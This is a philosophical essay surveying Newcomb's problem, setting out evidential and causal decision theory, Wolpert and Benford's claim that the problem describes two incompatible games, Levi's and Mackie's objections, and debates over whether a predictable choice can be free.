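# Newcomb's Problem and Game Theory: Are Decision Problems with Accurate Predictors Badly Specified, Already Solved, or a Reason for New Theories?

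## Newcomb's problem and the formal tools in dispute

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the field that studies which option an agent should choose given its beliefs and preferences. The agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000; the other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record forecast the agent's choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left that box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows these rules but not the forecast.

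| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people divide about evenly over what it is. Wolpert and Benford (2010) write in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* that Newcomb, who had worked with Benford, would have taken one box. Of the professional philosophers surveyed in 2020, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

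Newcomb's problem looks like a game because the predictor moves first and the payoff depends on both moves. Game theory is the mathematics of such interdependent choices, so it seems a natural place to look for the answer. Authors who have used it disagree about how many boxes to take, and some doubt that the problem, as usually stated, is specified well enough to have an answer.

### Nozick's two principles

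Nozick used the boxes to show that two respectable rules can conflict. Under the dominance principle, an agent should prefer an option that does better in every possible state of the world. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column of the table, so dominance favours it. Under the expected-utility principle, an agent should weight each outcome's utility (a number for how much the agent wants it, here in dollars) by its probability and pick the option with the highest total. Since the forecast is probably right, one-boxing probably brings $1,000,000 and two-boxing probably brings $1,000, so this principle favours one-boxing.

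Whether two-boxing dominates depends on how the decision table divides the states. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright (2008) set the usual table beside one whose columns are "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken". In the second table, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 or $0, and two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000. Neither option dominates, although nothing about the boxes has changed. An agent who wants to reason by dominance therefore needs grounds for trusting one division of the states over another.

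The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that he should not study because the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. The reasoning fails because studying changes the chance of passing. Dominance reasoning is reliable only when the states do not depend on the act. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Nozick's readers knew, avoids this mistake by using the probability of each state *given* each act. In Newcomb's problem, the same approach leads to one-boxing.

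Nozick then showed that this repair can also fail. Schmidtz and Wright retell his example of Joe, whose father was either Stu, who died of a heritable disease, or Tom, who did not. Stu's disease was genetically linked to an inclination towards academic life. Joe would rather be an academic, but becoming an athlete would be evidence that Tom was his father and that Joe is safe from the disease. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis, since nothing Joe does now can affect who his father was. The word "depend" is therefore ambiguous. The passing grade depends causally on studying, while the disease is only statistically linked to the career, as the contents of the opaque box are to the choice of boxes.

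### The evidential and causal calculations

Two theories grew out of that ambiguity. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by expected utility conditional on the act:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s),

where the sum runs over the states s, P(s | a) is the probability of the state given the act, and u(a, s) is the utility of doing a in state s. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would bring about. Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1972 that one replace P(s | a) with the probability of the conditional "if the agent did a, then s would obtain", and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print. Brian Skyrms and David Lewis avoided such conditionals. Lewis's version uses "dependency hypotheses", each of which states in full how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on the present act:

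U(a) = Σ P(k) × u(a, k),

with k running over those hypotheses. Their probabilities carry no condition on the act, and that is the whole difference in Newcomb's problem.

To put numbers in, let R be the predictor's conditional accuracy: the probability that the forecast is right given that the agent one-boxes, which for now equals the probability that it is right given that the agent two-boxes. Under EDT,

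V(one-boxing) = R × 1,000,000

V(two-boxing) = (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000 = (1 − R) × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

One-boxing has the higher expected value when 2,000,000 × R exceeds 1,001,000, so the predictor's accuracy, R, must be above 0.5005. At 90% accuracy, the figure Schmidtz and Wright use, the expected value is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing.

For CDT only two dependency hypotheses matter: the opaque box is full whatever the agent now does, or it is empty whatever the agent now does. Call the probability of the first q. Then

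U(one-boxing) = q × 1,000,000

U(two-boxing) = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

Two-boxing leads by $1,000 at any fixed q. This difference does not depend on R, so two-boxing still leads when the predictor is infallible. Some authors think one-boxing is plainly right in that case, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Howard Sobel for the opposite view, that certainty does not change the character of the choice.

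EDT and CDT recommend different choices once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, relies on this to describe versions of the problem that need no fantastic technology.

But EDT's recommendation depends on how accurate the predictor is among one-boxers and among two-boxers, not just on its overall accuracy. Suppose that 99 people in 100 two-box and that the predictor always forecasts two-boxing. It is right about 99% of people but wrong about every one-boxer. The opaque box is always empty, so EDT too recommends taking both boxes. If a is the accuracy among one-boxers and b the accuracy among two-boxers, EDT favours one-boxing when a + b is greater than 1.001. Here a = 0 and b = 1, so the sum is slightly too low. Isaac Levi made a related point in 1975. "Right 90 percent of the time"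 might naturally mean that 90% of the people whom the predictor expects to one-box do so. As Schmidtz and Wright note, that does not imply that the predictor foresees 90% of one-boxers.

Neal makes the requirement explicit and extends it to the agent's own beliefs, so that nothing the agent knows while deliberating should change the probability that the forecast is right, given either act. An agent who had peeked into the box would violate this condition, and then even EDT would recommend two-boxing. Neal also specifies that the agent plays only once, cares only about the money, and has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. Nozick had already set aside influence backwards in time and stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to choose at random.

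### Terms from game theory

A *game matrix* lists each player's options and what each player gets from every combination. In one simple game, Ann chooses up or down, Bob chooses left or right, and each gets 1 for up-left or down-right and 0 otherwise. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. Up-left and down-right are both Nash equilibria of this game. Strategies may also involve chance, as in matching pennies, where two people each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player whose choice the opponent can predict will lose, so in equilibrium both randomise evenly. Nozick's stipulation about random choosers removes this defence against prediction in Newcomb's problem.

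*Dominance* works in game theory as it did for the boxes. In the standard example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who both cooperate get 3 each, two who both defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is better whichever move the other player makes. By a standard lemma, an option is strictly dominated exactly when no belief about the other players would make it a best response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) adds that the lemma holds only if players believe that the others' choices do not depend on their own, a condition that matters a good deal for Newcomb's problem. If Ann thinks that Bob will match whatever she does, cooperating may be her rational choice, since she then expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

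A *game tree* shows moves in order. When a player cannot tell which of several points in the tree has been reached, those points form an *information set*, and the player must act the same way at all of them. If a predictor first fills a box or leaves it empty, and an agent then chooses without looking, the agent's two decision points form one information set. This tree represents the agent's ignorance but not yet the predictor's accuracy. A *strategy* is a full plan that specifies what the player does, possibly at random, at every information set.

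In a *Bayesian game*, players have private characteristics, called types, and assign probabilities to one another's types. For example, a sheriff faces an armed suspect who is a criminal with probability p and otherwise a civilian. Suppose that, whatever the sheriff does, a criminal does best to shoot and a civilian does best not to. The sheriff loses 2 by holding fire against a criminal, 1 by shooting a civilian, and nothing otherwise. The sheriff's expected loss is therefore 1 − p from shooting and 2p from holding fire, so the sheriff shoots if p is above one third. The sheriff works out how likely the suspect is to shoot from the probability that the suspect is a criminal. Types can link two players' behaviour even when neither player influences the other.

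### Terms from causal modelling

A *Bayes net* is a diagram of variables and arrows that shows how to write a joint probability distribution as a product of the probabilities of each variable given the variables with arrows into it. Suppose half of a population has a genetic lesion, and smoking itself has no effect on cancer. Of those with the lesion, 80% smoke and 50% get cancer. Of those without it, 20% smoke and 10% get cancer. The net has one arrow from lesion to smoking and another from lesion to cancer. With these invented figures, 42% of smokers get cancer, compared with 18% of non-smokers.

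An *intervention* sets a variable from outside and removes the arrows pointing into it. The cancer rate is 30% whether we force everybody to smoke or forbid it, because smoking is then no longer evidence of the lesion.

The two decision theories differ in the same way. In the notation of *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026), EDT maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility among agents who do a, and CDT maximises E(U(a)), the average utility if an intervention set the act to a. The paper also gives a causal diagram for Newcomb's problem, in which the prediction and the choice are both influenced by the decision theory the agent follows and by background facts such as age and education. No arrow runs between the choice and the prediction, because the prediction is made first and the agent has not seen it when choosing. Conditioning on the choice therefore changes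 the probability of each prediction, but intervening on the choice does not.

### Representing the problem and solving it

Disputes about whether game theory "can handle" predictors often confuse whether a formalism can represent Newcomb's problem with whether it recommends the right choice. Someone may accept every arrow in Sjölander's diagram and still not know which of the two expectations to maximise. And a convinced two-boxer may think the payoff table represents the problem poorly, since it leaves out the predictor's accuracy.

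Sjölander adds another quantity that one can compute from the same diagram. It concerns a policy-maker who could impose one decision theory on a whole population. Given accurate beliefs and a sufficiently accurate predictor, people who follow CDT two-box and people who follow EDT one-box. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. The CDT population gains $1,000 per person from the transparent box and loses Δ × $1,000,000 per person from the opaque one, so it comes out ahead only if Δ is below 0.001. The evidential threshold has the same form, with a + b − 1 in place of Δ. But a + b − 1 measures how closely the forecast correlates with the act, while Δ measures how much the agent's decision theory *causally* affects the forecast. The usual story specifies the correlation but not the causal effect. Even a known Δ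 would settle only which theory a policy-maker should impose, and a defender of CDT can accept that answer and still say that an agent standing before the boxes should take both.

### Three ways to be ill-specified

Critics who call Newcomb's problem badly posed may have quite different defects in mind.

A problem is under-specified if its statement leaves out information and so fits several formal models that give different answers. This can be fixed by adding the missing facts. Levi's complaint about accuracy is about missing information of this kind, and Neal answers it by stipulating conditional accuracy. Sjölander makes a similar complaint about theorists, who often claim that one decision theory outperforms another without defining what performing well means.

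The conditions may instead contradict one another. If so, making the problem coherent would require dropping at least one condition, not adding detail. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that no conceivable situation satisfies everything readers would naturally take the problem to require.

The agent may also not have a free choice. If the agent's character already fixes the choice, advice seems to come too late, even though the story is complete and consistent. According to Neal, Mackie considered the question of what to do "idle" in that case, but took a softer view where character does not rigidly determine the choice. Neal requires only that agents be free in the ordinary sense of being able to reconsider and change their minds, which they may be even if their choices have causes.

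A separate complaint is that the problem is unrealistic. Arif Ahmed, who has written at length on EDT, calls it a science-fictional situation that no real person has faced or will face. But a far-fetched problem can still be well specified, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that decision theory should cover every possible decision problem, realistic or not.

Wolpert and Benford hold that the familiar story describes two different games. Mackie and others think the story is incoherent or gives the agent no real choice. Some hold that ordinary Bayesian game theory can handle predictors once the game is fully specified, and some that a predictor who simulates the agent only adds another point at which the agent may be deciding. Others want new equilibrium concepts, because Nash equilibrium holds the other players' strategies fixed while one player considers a change. Defenders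 of EDT and of CDT mostly accept the problem and disagree about the answer. Still others propose functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure instead of a single act, or updateless decision theory (UDT), in which it chooses its whole strategy.

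## The claim that the problem describes two different games

Wolpert and Benford argue that one-boxers and two-boxers have different games in mind. Each camp solves its own game correctly, but the usual statement of Newcomb's problem doesn't specify which of the two the agent is playing. To make this argument, Wolpert and Benford use an extension of game theory in which players control parts of a probability distribution. The extension comes from earlier work, partly Wolpert's own, where it was needed to prove that any given prediction algorithm must fail on at least one task, a theorem that does not itself resolve Newcomb's problem.

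### Fearful's game and Realist's game

Write y for the agent's choice and g for the prediction, each of which is either "one" or "two". The joint distribution P(y, g) gives the probability of each of the four combinations, and one can factorise it in two ways:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g).

Both lines hold algebraically for any joint distribution. They become competing readings of the problem only when someone specifies which player controls which factor. Wolpert and Benford attribute one reading to each of two imaginary reasoners, Fearful and Realist.

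Fearful starts from the predictor's skill. If the predictor has an accurate algorithm, Fearful reasons, then the predictor sets P(g | y), the probability of each forecast given each choice, and nothing the agent does can alter it. The agent sets P(y), and this is what free will amounts to for Fearful. Suppose the conditional accuracy is R for both choices and the agent one-boxes with probability p. The agent's expected payoff is

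p × R × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × [(1 − R) × 1,000,000 + 1,000].

The expected payoff grows with p whenever R is above 0.5005, so the agent should one-box for certain. With a perfect predictor, the payoff is then $1,000,000.

Realist starts from the order of events. The agent chooses after the forecast and without knowing it. Realist takes this to mean that the agent may pick any distribution over the two choices, call it h(y), and make P(y | g) equal to h(y) whatever the forecast was. The predictor sets only P(g). Choice and forecast are then statistically independent, and the joint distribution is simply P(y) × P(g). If q is the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing, the expected payoff is

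q × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000.

This is largest at p = 0 for every value of q, so the agent should take both boxes.

The predictor has more to decide in Fearful's game than in Realist's. It picks two numbers there, one for how it responds to each choice, where Realist's predictor picks a single number. If chance plays no part, Fearful's predictor has four possible rules:

| Predictor's rule | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays |
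|---|---|---|
| Forecast "one" whatever the agent chooses | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Forecast "two" whatever the agent chooses | $0 | $1,000 |
| Forecast the agent's actual choice | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Forecast the opposite of the agent's choice | $0 | $1,001,000 |

Realist's game contains only the top two rows, and two-boxing does better in both, so it is dominant. Fearful's game also includes the rule that matches the forecast to the choice. Two-boxing does much worse against that rule, so neither choice is dominant. Wolpert and Benford conclude that Nozick's two principles do not conflict, because Realist is also maximising expected utility in the game where Realist's answer is correct. They attribute the apparent conflict to "being sloppy" about which game the agent is in.

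### Why the two games cannot be merged

Wolpert and Benford devote most of their formal work to ruling out a combination of the two games, which someone might say is the real problem. In that combination, the predictor is as good as Fearful believes and the agent is as free as Realist believes.

In their extended game theory, a strategy is the set of all joint distributions compatible with what the player has fixed. In matching pennies, for example, a player who decides to show heads 30% of the time has chosen the set of all distributions in which the two coins are independent and that player shows heads 30% of the time. The other player's decision corresponds to a similar set, and exactly one distribution belongs to both. A game is *proper* if every combination of strategies has exactly one distribution in common, as in all conventional games. It is *over-played* if some combination has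 none in common, which means the players have fixed things that cannot all hold. It is *under-played* if some combination has several in common, which leaves the outcome not well defined.

Wolpert and Benford try three ways of merging the two games. The first gives each player all the strategies from both games. If the predictor then makes its forecast match the choice, the agent's h(y) determines P(g), which the predictor is supposed to set in Realist's game, and the merged game is over-played. The second lets the agent set P(y), as in Fearful's game, and the predictor set P(g), as in Realist's. This works, but the result is the same as Realist's game. The third gives the agent the freedom it has in Realist's game and the predictor the control over P(g | y) it has in Fearful's. This is probably closest to what readers of the story imagine, but a few lines of algebra show that it fails.

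Let α be the predictor's conditional accuracy, the same for both choices and above one half, and let z be the probability that the agent one-boxes. The four joint probabilities are:

| | Forecast "one" | Forecast "two" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | α × z | (1 − α) × z |
| Agent two-boxes | (1 − α) × (1 − z) | α × (1 − z) |

If the choice is independent of the forecast, the ratio of one-boxing to two-boxing must be the same in both columns. Cross-multiplying gives

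α² × z × (1 − z) = (1 − α)² × z × (1 − z).

Since α is above one half, α² is larger than (1 − α)², so the two sides can be equal only if z × (1 − z) is zero, which means z is 0 or 1. With an accurate predictor, the choice is therefore independent of the forecast only when the agent chooses with certainty. This conflicts with Realist's assumption that the agent can choose any h(y).

Take an accuracy of 0.9 and an agent who is equally likely to take one box or two:

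| | Forecast "one" | Forecast "two" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Agent two-boxes | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The agent one-boxes with probability 0.9 after a forecast of "one" and 0.1 after a forecast of "two", but independence would require 0.5 in both cases. If the agent did choose at 50:50 regardless of the forecast, the predictor would be right exactly half the time. Wolpert and Benford observe that Realist's agent could thereby change the predictor's accuracy. In their example, the agent takes both boxes with probability 3/4 whatever the forecast, so the most accurate predictor would forecast "two" every time and be right in 75% of cases.

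The proof leaves two strategies, certain one-boxing and certain two-boxing, which are the only options most discussions consider. Under either one, the choice is trivially independent of the forecast because it never varies. But Realist's other premise fails, because the choice affects P(g). At an accuracy of 0.9, the forecast is "one" with probability 0.9 for a certain one-boxer and 0.1 for a certain two-boxer. Wolpert and Benford add that one-boxing pays better, so an agent in this hybrid should one-box, as Fearful does.

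A shorter version of their paper, from February 2010, considers an agent who chooses which game to play and then how to play it. In Fearful's game with a perfect predictor, one-boxing yields $1,000,000. In Realist's game, two-boxing yields $1,000 plus q × $1,000,000. Wolpert and Benford calculate that the agent should therefore prefer Realist's game only if q is above 0.999, and otherwise choose Fearful's. They then print the symbol for taking both boxes, but the calculation makes sense only if the agent takes one. Newcomb's story does not specify q or include a choice of games.

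### Accuracy, payoffs and the order of events

Wolpert and Benford also conclude that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant, because the impossibility proof works for almost any α. Much of the literature had concentrated on accuracy, but they call perfect prediction a red herring, since the two games are incompatible at 60% accuracy just as they are at 100%.

Wolpert and Benford are right that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant to their proof, but Fearful's recommendation depends on it, as they say when they first set it out. At an accuracy of 0.5002, the two games are still incompatible because the forecast still depends slightly on the choice. But the expected payoff in Fearful's game is then $500,200 from one-boxing and $500,800 from two-boxing, so Fearful and Realist both take two boxes and there is no paradox. The games' incompatibility alone therefore cannot explain why Newcomb's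 problem is puzzling. Their claim that the payoffs are irrelevant is also correct about the proof but not about the recommendations. If the transparent box held $2,000,000, the games would remain incompatible, but two-boxing would be the right answer to both.

Wolpert and Benford's formulas contain no time variable, so their theorem stays the same if the "prediction" comes after the choice. The predictor might use data gathered later, or might watch the agent choose. Fearful would then worry about being observed instead of being foreseen. Realist would have to believe that the agent can hide the choice so completely that the predictor can only guess. Wolpert and Benford think this version shows how different the two sets of assumptions are, and they say they do not mean it as an argument for either.

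A causal decision theorist's answer, however, depends on when the opaque box is filled. If somebody fills it after watching her choose, leaving the transparent box behind causes the opaque box to contain $1,000,000, so CDT recommends one-boxing. If the box was already full or empty before she chose, CDT recommends two-boxing. The joint probabilities may be the same in both cases, so the order of events is irrelevant only if the joint distribution contains everything relevant to the decision, which causal decision theorists deny.

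Fearful's reading has its own difficulty with time, because Wolpert and Benford acknowledge that, in causal language, the agent's choice influences the prediction in Fearful's game. In conventional terms, the agent would have to move first and the predictor respond after seeing the move, which contradicts the story. They treat this as a reason to use extended game theory, but it might equally be a reason to doubt that Fearful's game, understood causally, is a reading of Newcomb's problem at all. In 2009 the philosopher Mark Sainsbury similarly suggested that people are drawn to expected utility to the extent that they imagine backward causation, and to dominance to the extent that they exclude it, and so have different cases in mind. But Nozick did exclude influence backwards in time, and many people still take one box.

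### Levi's complaint about the predictor's record

Isaac Levi had found a different gap in the problem's specification thirty-five years earlier. According to Neal, Levi took the predictor's high accuracy to mean a high overall probability of being correct. That does not determine how accurate the predictor is for each choice, so Levi concluded that the problem has no determinate solution.

Suppose that 990 of 1,000 agents take both boxes and 10 take one. A predictor that always forecasts "two" is 99% accurate, but so is one that correctly predicts all 10 one-boxers and 980 of the 990 two-boxers.

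| Predictor | Right about one-boxers | Right about two-boxers | Right overall | Average payoff to one-boxers | Average payoff to two-boxers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts "two" | 0 of 10 | 990 of 990 | 99% | $0 | $1,000 |
| Recognises most agents | 10 of 10 | 980 of 990 | 99% | $1,000,000 | about $11,100 |

EDT recommends two-boxing against the predictor that always predicts "two", but it recommends one-boxing against the other. An agent who knew only the 99% figure could not tell which recommendation applied, so a problem that gives only that figure is under-specified in the strict sense.

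A predictor's apparent accuracy also depends on whether its record is sorted by forecast or by choice. The predictor that recognises most agents forecasts "one" for 20 people, 10 of whom actually one-box, so its "one" forecasts are right half the time. Yet it forecasts "one" for every person who one-boxes. Sorting by forecast gives P(y | g) and sorting by choice gives P(g | y), and converting between them requires knowing how common one-boxing is.

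Levi's example gives Wolpert and Benford some unexpected support. Its predictor always says "two" and is right 99% of the time, yet its forecast is independent of the choice, as Realist assumes. More generally, when some agents take one box and others take two, choice and forecast are independent if and only if a + b = 1, where a and b are again the predictor's accuracies among one-boxers and among two-boxers. So if "accurate" means only "usually right", the problem's description is consistent with Realist's game as well as Fearful's.

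But Neal closes that gap by stipulating high accuracy for each choice, which puts a + b well above 1 and rules out Realist's independence. Levi's complaint identifies a defect in careless statements of the problem, but repairing it does not end the dispute, because most two-boxers accept Neal's requirement and still take both boxes.

### Li and Zenker's proof

Li and Zenker (2021), in *Newcomb's problem isn't a choice dilemma*, defend a modified version of the two-games view. They hold that the original problem lacks the causal information needed to determine its probability structure. With that information, they argue, calculating expected utility is enough to identify the rational choice, and the dilemma disappears. They also promise "a crucial correction" to Wolpert and Benford's formal proof.

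Their proof does without a numerical accuracy. It begins by setting the two factorisations equal:

P(y) × P(g | y) = P(g) × P(y | g).

It follows that P(g | y) = P(g) exactly when P(y | g) = P(y), since independence is symmetric. Li and Zenker argue that two-boxers must accept P(y | g) = P(y), because they hold that the choice is causally independent of the forecast. One-boxers hold that the forecast is very accurate, so they must accept that P(g | y) differs from P(g). These commitments contradict each other, which completes the proof. Li and Zenker also redraw the two-boxers' Bayes net so that it has no arrow between forecast and choice, and has one from the forecast directly to the outcome.

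Li and Zenker change what the proof assumes. Wolpert and Benford assume a conditional accuracy and work out which choices could still be independent of the forecast. They find two exceptions, both choices made with certainty. Li and Zenker assume dependence from the start, so those exceptions never come up and the contradiction is immediate. Their version is shorter and easier to follow, but Wolpert and Benford's lemma is valid as it stands and gives more information, because it shows exactly where accuracy and independence can coexist.

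Li and Zenker's derivation also makes two weak steps easy to see. The first goes from "very accurate" to "P(g | y) differs from P(g)". Levi's predictor that always says "two" is a counterexample, unless accuracy means accuracy for each choice. The second step, from causal independence to statistical independence, is a more serious problem. In the lesion example, smoking and cancer are correlated although smoking has no effect on cancer. Similarly, a two-boxer can consistently say that the choice of boxes has no influence on the forecast but is correlated with it. She then does not accept P(y | g) = P(y), so the contradiction does not arise for her.

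### A common cause of the choice and the forecast

Neal makes this objection directly against Wolpert and Benford. He writes that Realist's reading discards the defining feature of the problem, that the predictor has some skill. A two-boxer need not discard it, because a forecast can depend probabilistically on the choice without depending on it causally. Neal himself stipulates the same high conditional accuracy that Fearful relies on, yet he recommends taking both boxes in scenarios that are possible with present-day technology.

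CDT was designed for this combination. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger traces its various forms to cases in which acts are correlated with states they do not causally influence. Neal cites Lewis's insistence on unconditional probabilities for the dependency hypotheses. Probabilities conditional on the act can differ, but Lewis's formula leaves them out because they reflect what the act is evidence of as well as what it would bring about.

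Realist and a causal decision theorist can both take two boxes but have different expectations about the opaque one. After deciding to take both, Realist must think the opaque box is exactly as likely to be full as it would have been if he had decided to take one. A causal decision theorist who knows that the predictor is right 90% of the time expects to leave with $1,000. She thinks she would have left with nothing if she had taken only the opaque box, because it was probably already empty.

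A model with a third variable represents this position. Suppose that half of all agents have a temperament that leads them to one-box 90% of the time, and that the rest have a temperament that leads them to two-box 90% of the time. The predictor reads the temperament without error from a questionnaire and forecasts accordingly. With k for the temperament, the joint distribution factorises as

P(k, y, g) = P(k) × P(y | k) × P(g | k).

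Temperament causes both the choice and the forecast, and neither of these causes the other. The probability that an agent one-boxes and the predictor foresees it is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the probability that an agent one-boxes and the predictor expected two-boxing is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Both figures match the earlier table for an accuracy of 0.9 and a 50:50 choice, as do the other two cells.

Wolpert and Benford are right that two variables allow only two factorisations. But their argument also requires that the choice and the forecast be the only variables that matter, and nothing in the story supports this. The predictor must base its forecast on something, and if its evidence is connected with the agent's later choice, there is a third variable. The model with temperaments is a single, consistent Bayes net in which the forecast comes first, the predictor has real skill, and the choice does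 not influence the forecast.

This model also differs from both of their games. Realist's independence assumption plainly fails in it. Fearful's assumption that the agent can change P(y) while P(g | y) stays fixed also fails, though less obviously. If somebody from outside made every agent take one box, the predictor would still forecast "two" for half of them, and its accuracy among one-boxers would drop from 90% to 50%.

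An agent in this model who does not know her own temperament can make both standard calculations. At 90% accuracy, EDT gives the same values as before, $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. CDT holds the probability of a full box at one half and gives $500,000 and $501,000. The theories therefore give different recommendations for the same fully specified game. (An agent who knew her temperament would also know the contents of the box, and both theories would recommend taking both boxes.) The original story may lack the causal information that Li and Zenker ask for, since it describes the predictor's success but not what the forecast is based on. Supplying that information, however, does not make the recommendations agree.

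Wolpert and Benford could reply that their analysis uses only probability theory and the standard axioms of expected utility, and that it avoids controversial notions such as causality. I do not think this helps them, because

 the axioms rank gambles and do not determine which gamble an act amounts to. When a choice is evidence for something it does not influence, one can attach to it either the payoffs to expect on learning of the choice or the payoffs it would bring about. Fearful's calculation attaches the former, as EDT does. Their talk of what each player can "set" and what the other cannot "affect" is hard to understand except as talk about causal control, whatever name one gives it.

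Positing a common cause does not settle what the agent should do either. Sjölander's diagram includes one, and CDT still recommends taking two boxes. Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, start from a common cause and argue for taking one box. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which is effective only if the golfer follows through after the ball has left. They argue that a rational person's intentions must likewise be coherent over time, so the choice belongs to an extended process that also produces the prediction, and the usual argument for two-boxing is mistaken. Neal objects that people can reconsider an opinion and reach a quite different conclusion. He makes the same objection to Wolfgang Spohn, who holds that the agent has in effect decided before the prediction, even if she has never thought about the question. These authors largely agree about the causal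 arrows but disagree about where in the diagram the decision takes place.

### What the theorem still rules out

Wolpert and Benford's lemma constrains anyone who models the predictor. In the example with temperaments, suppose that agents of both kinds began choosing by a fair coin toss. The predictor would read their temperaments as well as before but would be right only half the time. Its 90% accuracy depends on how agents of each kind actually choose, so it cannot be guaranteed for every way they might choose. Anyone who assumes that agents can randomise at will, independently of everything the predictor can detect, has to give up the guarantee. Nozick's rule about random choosers keeps such agents from profiting, but it does not make their choices easier to predict.

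The two-boxers' argument does not require that power. It requires only that the agent can take either option and that the contents of the opaque box will be the same whichever she takes. This claim concerns one agent on one occasion, so it is compatible with a record in which most people who took both boxes found the opaque one empty.

Wolpert and Benford describe the defect in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They write that Newcomb's question leaves open which game the agent is playing, which would make it under-specified. They also write of a "fundamental contradiction built into" the scenario, which would make it incoherent. Their proof supports the charge of contradiction only if the story gives the agent complete control over P(y | g) and the predictor complete control over P(g | y). Nozick's version gives the agent only a choice between two options and the predictor only a good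 record. The model with temperaments shows that these are compatible, at least when the record is imperfect.

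## The claim that the problem is incoherent or leaves no free choice

Some critics would accept the arithmetic of the model with temperaments but deny that anyone in it faces a decision. They hold that no way of filling in the details of Newcomb's story gives a genuine decision problem, so it is a mistake to ask how many boxes to take. In *Demons, Deceivers And Liars*, Slezak (2006) calls this the "no box" view and counts himself among its defenders, along with Roy Sorensen, Graham Priest, and Stephen Maitzen and Garnett Wilson.

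### Mackie's survey of predictors

Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, imagines a predictor who has been right about everyone who has played so far, and surveys the ways this record might have come about. In each case it is fairly clear what the player should do, but the case lacks something that readers took to be part of the problem.

| How the predictor succeeds | What the player should do | What the case lacks |
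|---|---|---|
| A hidden trapdoor removes the money if the player takes both boxes | Take one box | Contents that are final before the choice |
| The choice acts backwards in time on the forecast | Take one box | A forecast that the choice cannot influence |
| The game is repeated, and the predictor learns from earlier rounds | Take one box | A choice with no effect on later forecasts |
| The player can shape her character before an infallible predictor studies it | Become a one-boxer | A decisive choice that comes after the forecast |
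| The predictor hypnotises players into doing what it forecast | Nothing, since the hypnosis decides | An open choice |
| The predictor has an infallible psychological theory | Nothing, since her character decides | An open choice |
| The predictor has been lucky | Take both boxes | A record that says anything about this forecast |
| The predictor uses hypnosis or psychology that a few players can escape | Take both boxes | A reliable link between forecast and choice for those few |

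Mackie adds that the best character to have, if one could develop it, is one that fools the predictor. A player with this character would look like a one-boxer, and might even intend at first to take one box, but would change her mind at the last minute. But if players can do this, the predictor isn't reliable. Mackie concludes that the paradoxical situation, on its intended interpretation, "simply cannot occur". The blogger thiagovscoelho uses that sentence as a motto in *against newcomb* (2025).

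The first three rows are uncontroversial because EDT and CDT both recommend taking one box when taking both causes the loss of the large prize. The argument depends on the psychological predictors, for which Mackie offers two possibilities: either the player's character determines her choice and deliberation makes no difference, or the predictor's theory doesn't apply to her and the predictor's record is no evidence about her.

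The model with temperaments is a third possibility. Every agent in it deliberates, and some decide against their temperament, but the predictor is still right nine times in ten. If the predictor's past players included people who had weighed both arguments about the boxes, its record covers people who deliberate, and a new player has no obvious reason to think she is an exception. Mackie is right that she would have such a reason if she knew she was one of the few players the predictor gets wrong, but most players can't know this about themselves.

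### Whether a predictable act can be free

A more general argument is that if an act can be reliably predicted, it isn't free. Suppose someone will lose a large sum if an opponent can guess her moves, and the opponent still guesses three in four of them. However hard she tries, she can't stop the opponent from guessing most of her moves, so she may seem not to control them.

A player can't control how predictable she is. People are bad at acting randomly, and an experienced opponent can exploit this, but she still chose each move for a reason and could have made another if she had seen a better reason. Similarly, a chess coach may know that a pupil will find the forced win, but the pupil still finds it by thinking, and the forecast is accurate because the coach anticipates that thinking.

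thiagovscoelho has an argument meant to cover cases like this one. It starts from the work of Terence Horgan, a defender of one-boxing, who says the agent in Newcomb's problem has "act-independent knowledge" that the forecast will probably match her choice. By this he means knowledge that doesn't rest on evidence about which act she will perform. According to thiagovscoelho, nobody can have such knowledge while making a decision. The agent might know that forecast and act match because she knows both of them, but then her knowledge isn't act-independent. Or she might know of a mechanism that connects the causes of one with the causes of the other. If that mechanism bypasses her deliberation, she has nothing to decide. If it leaves her deliberation effective, she can't know in advance that the forecast will match.

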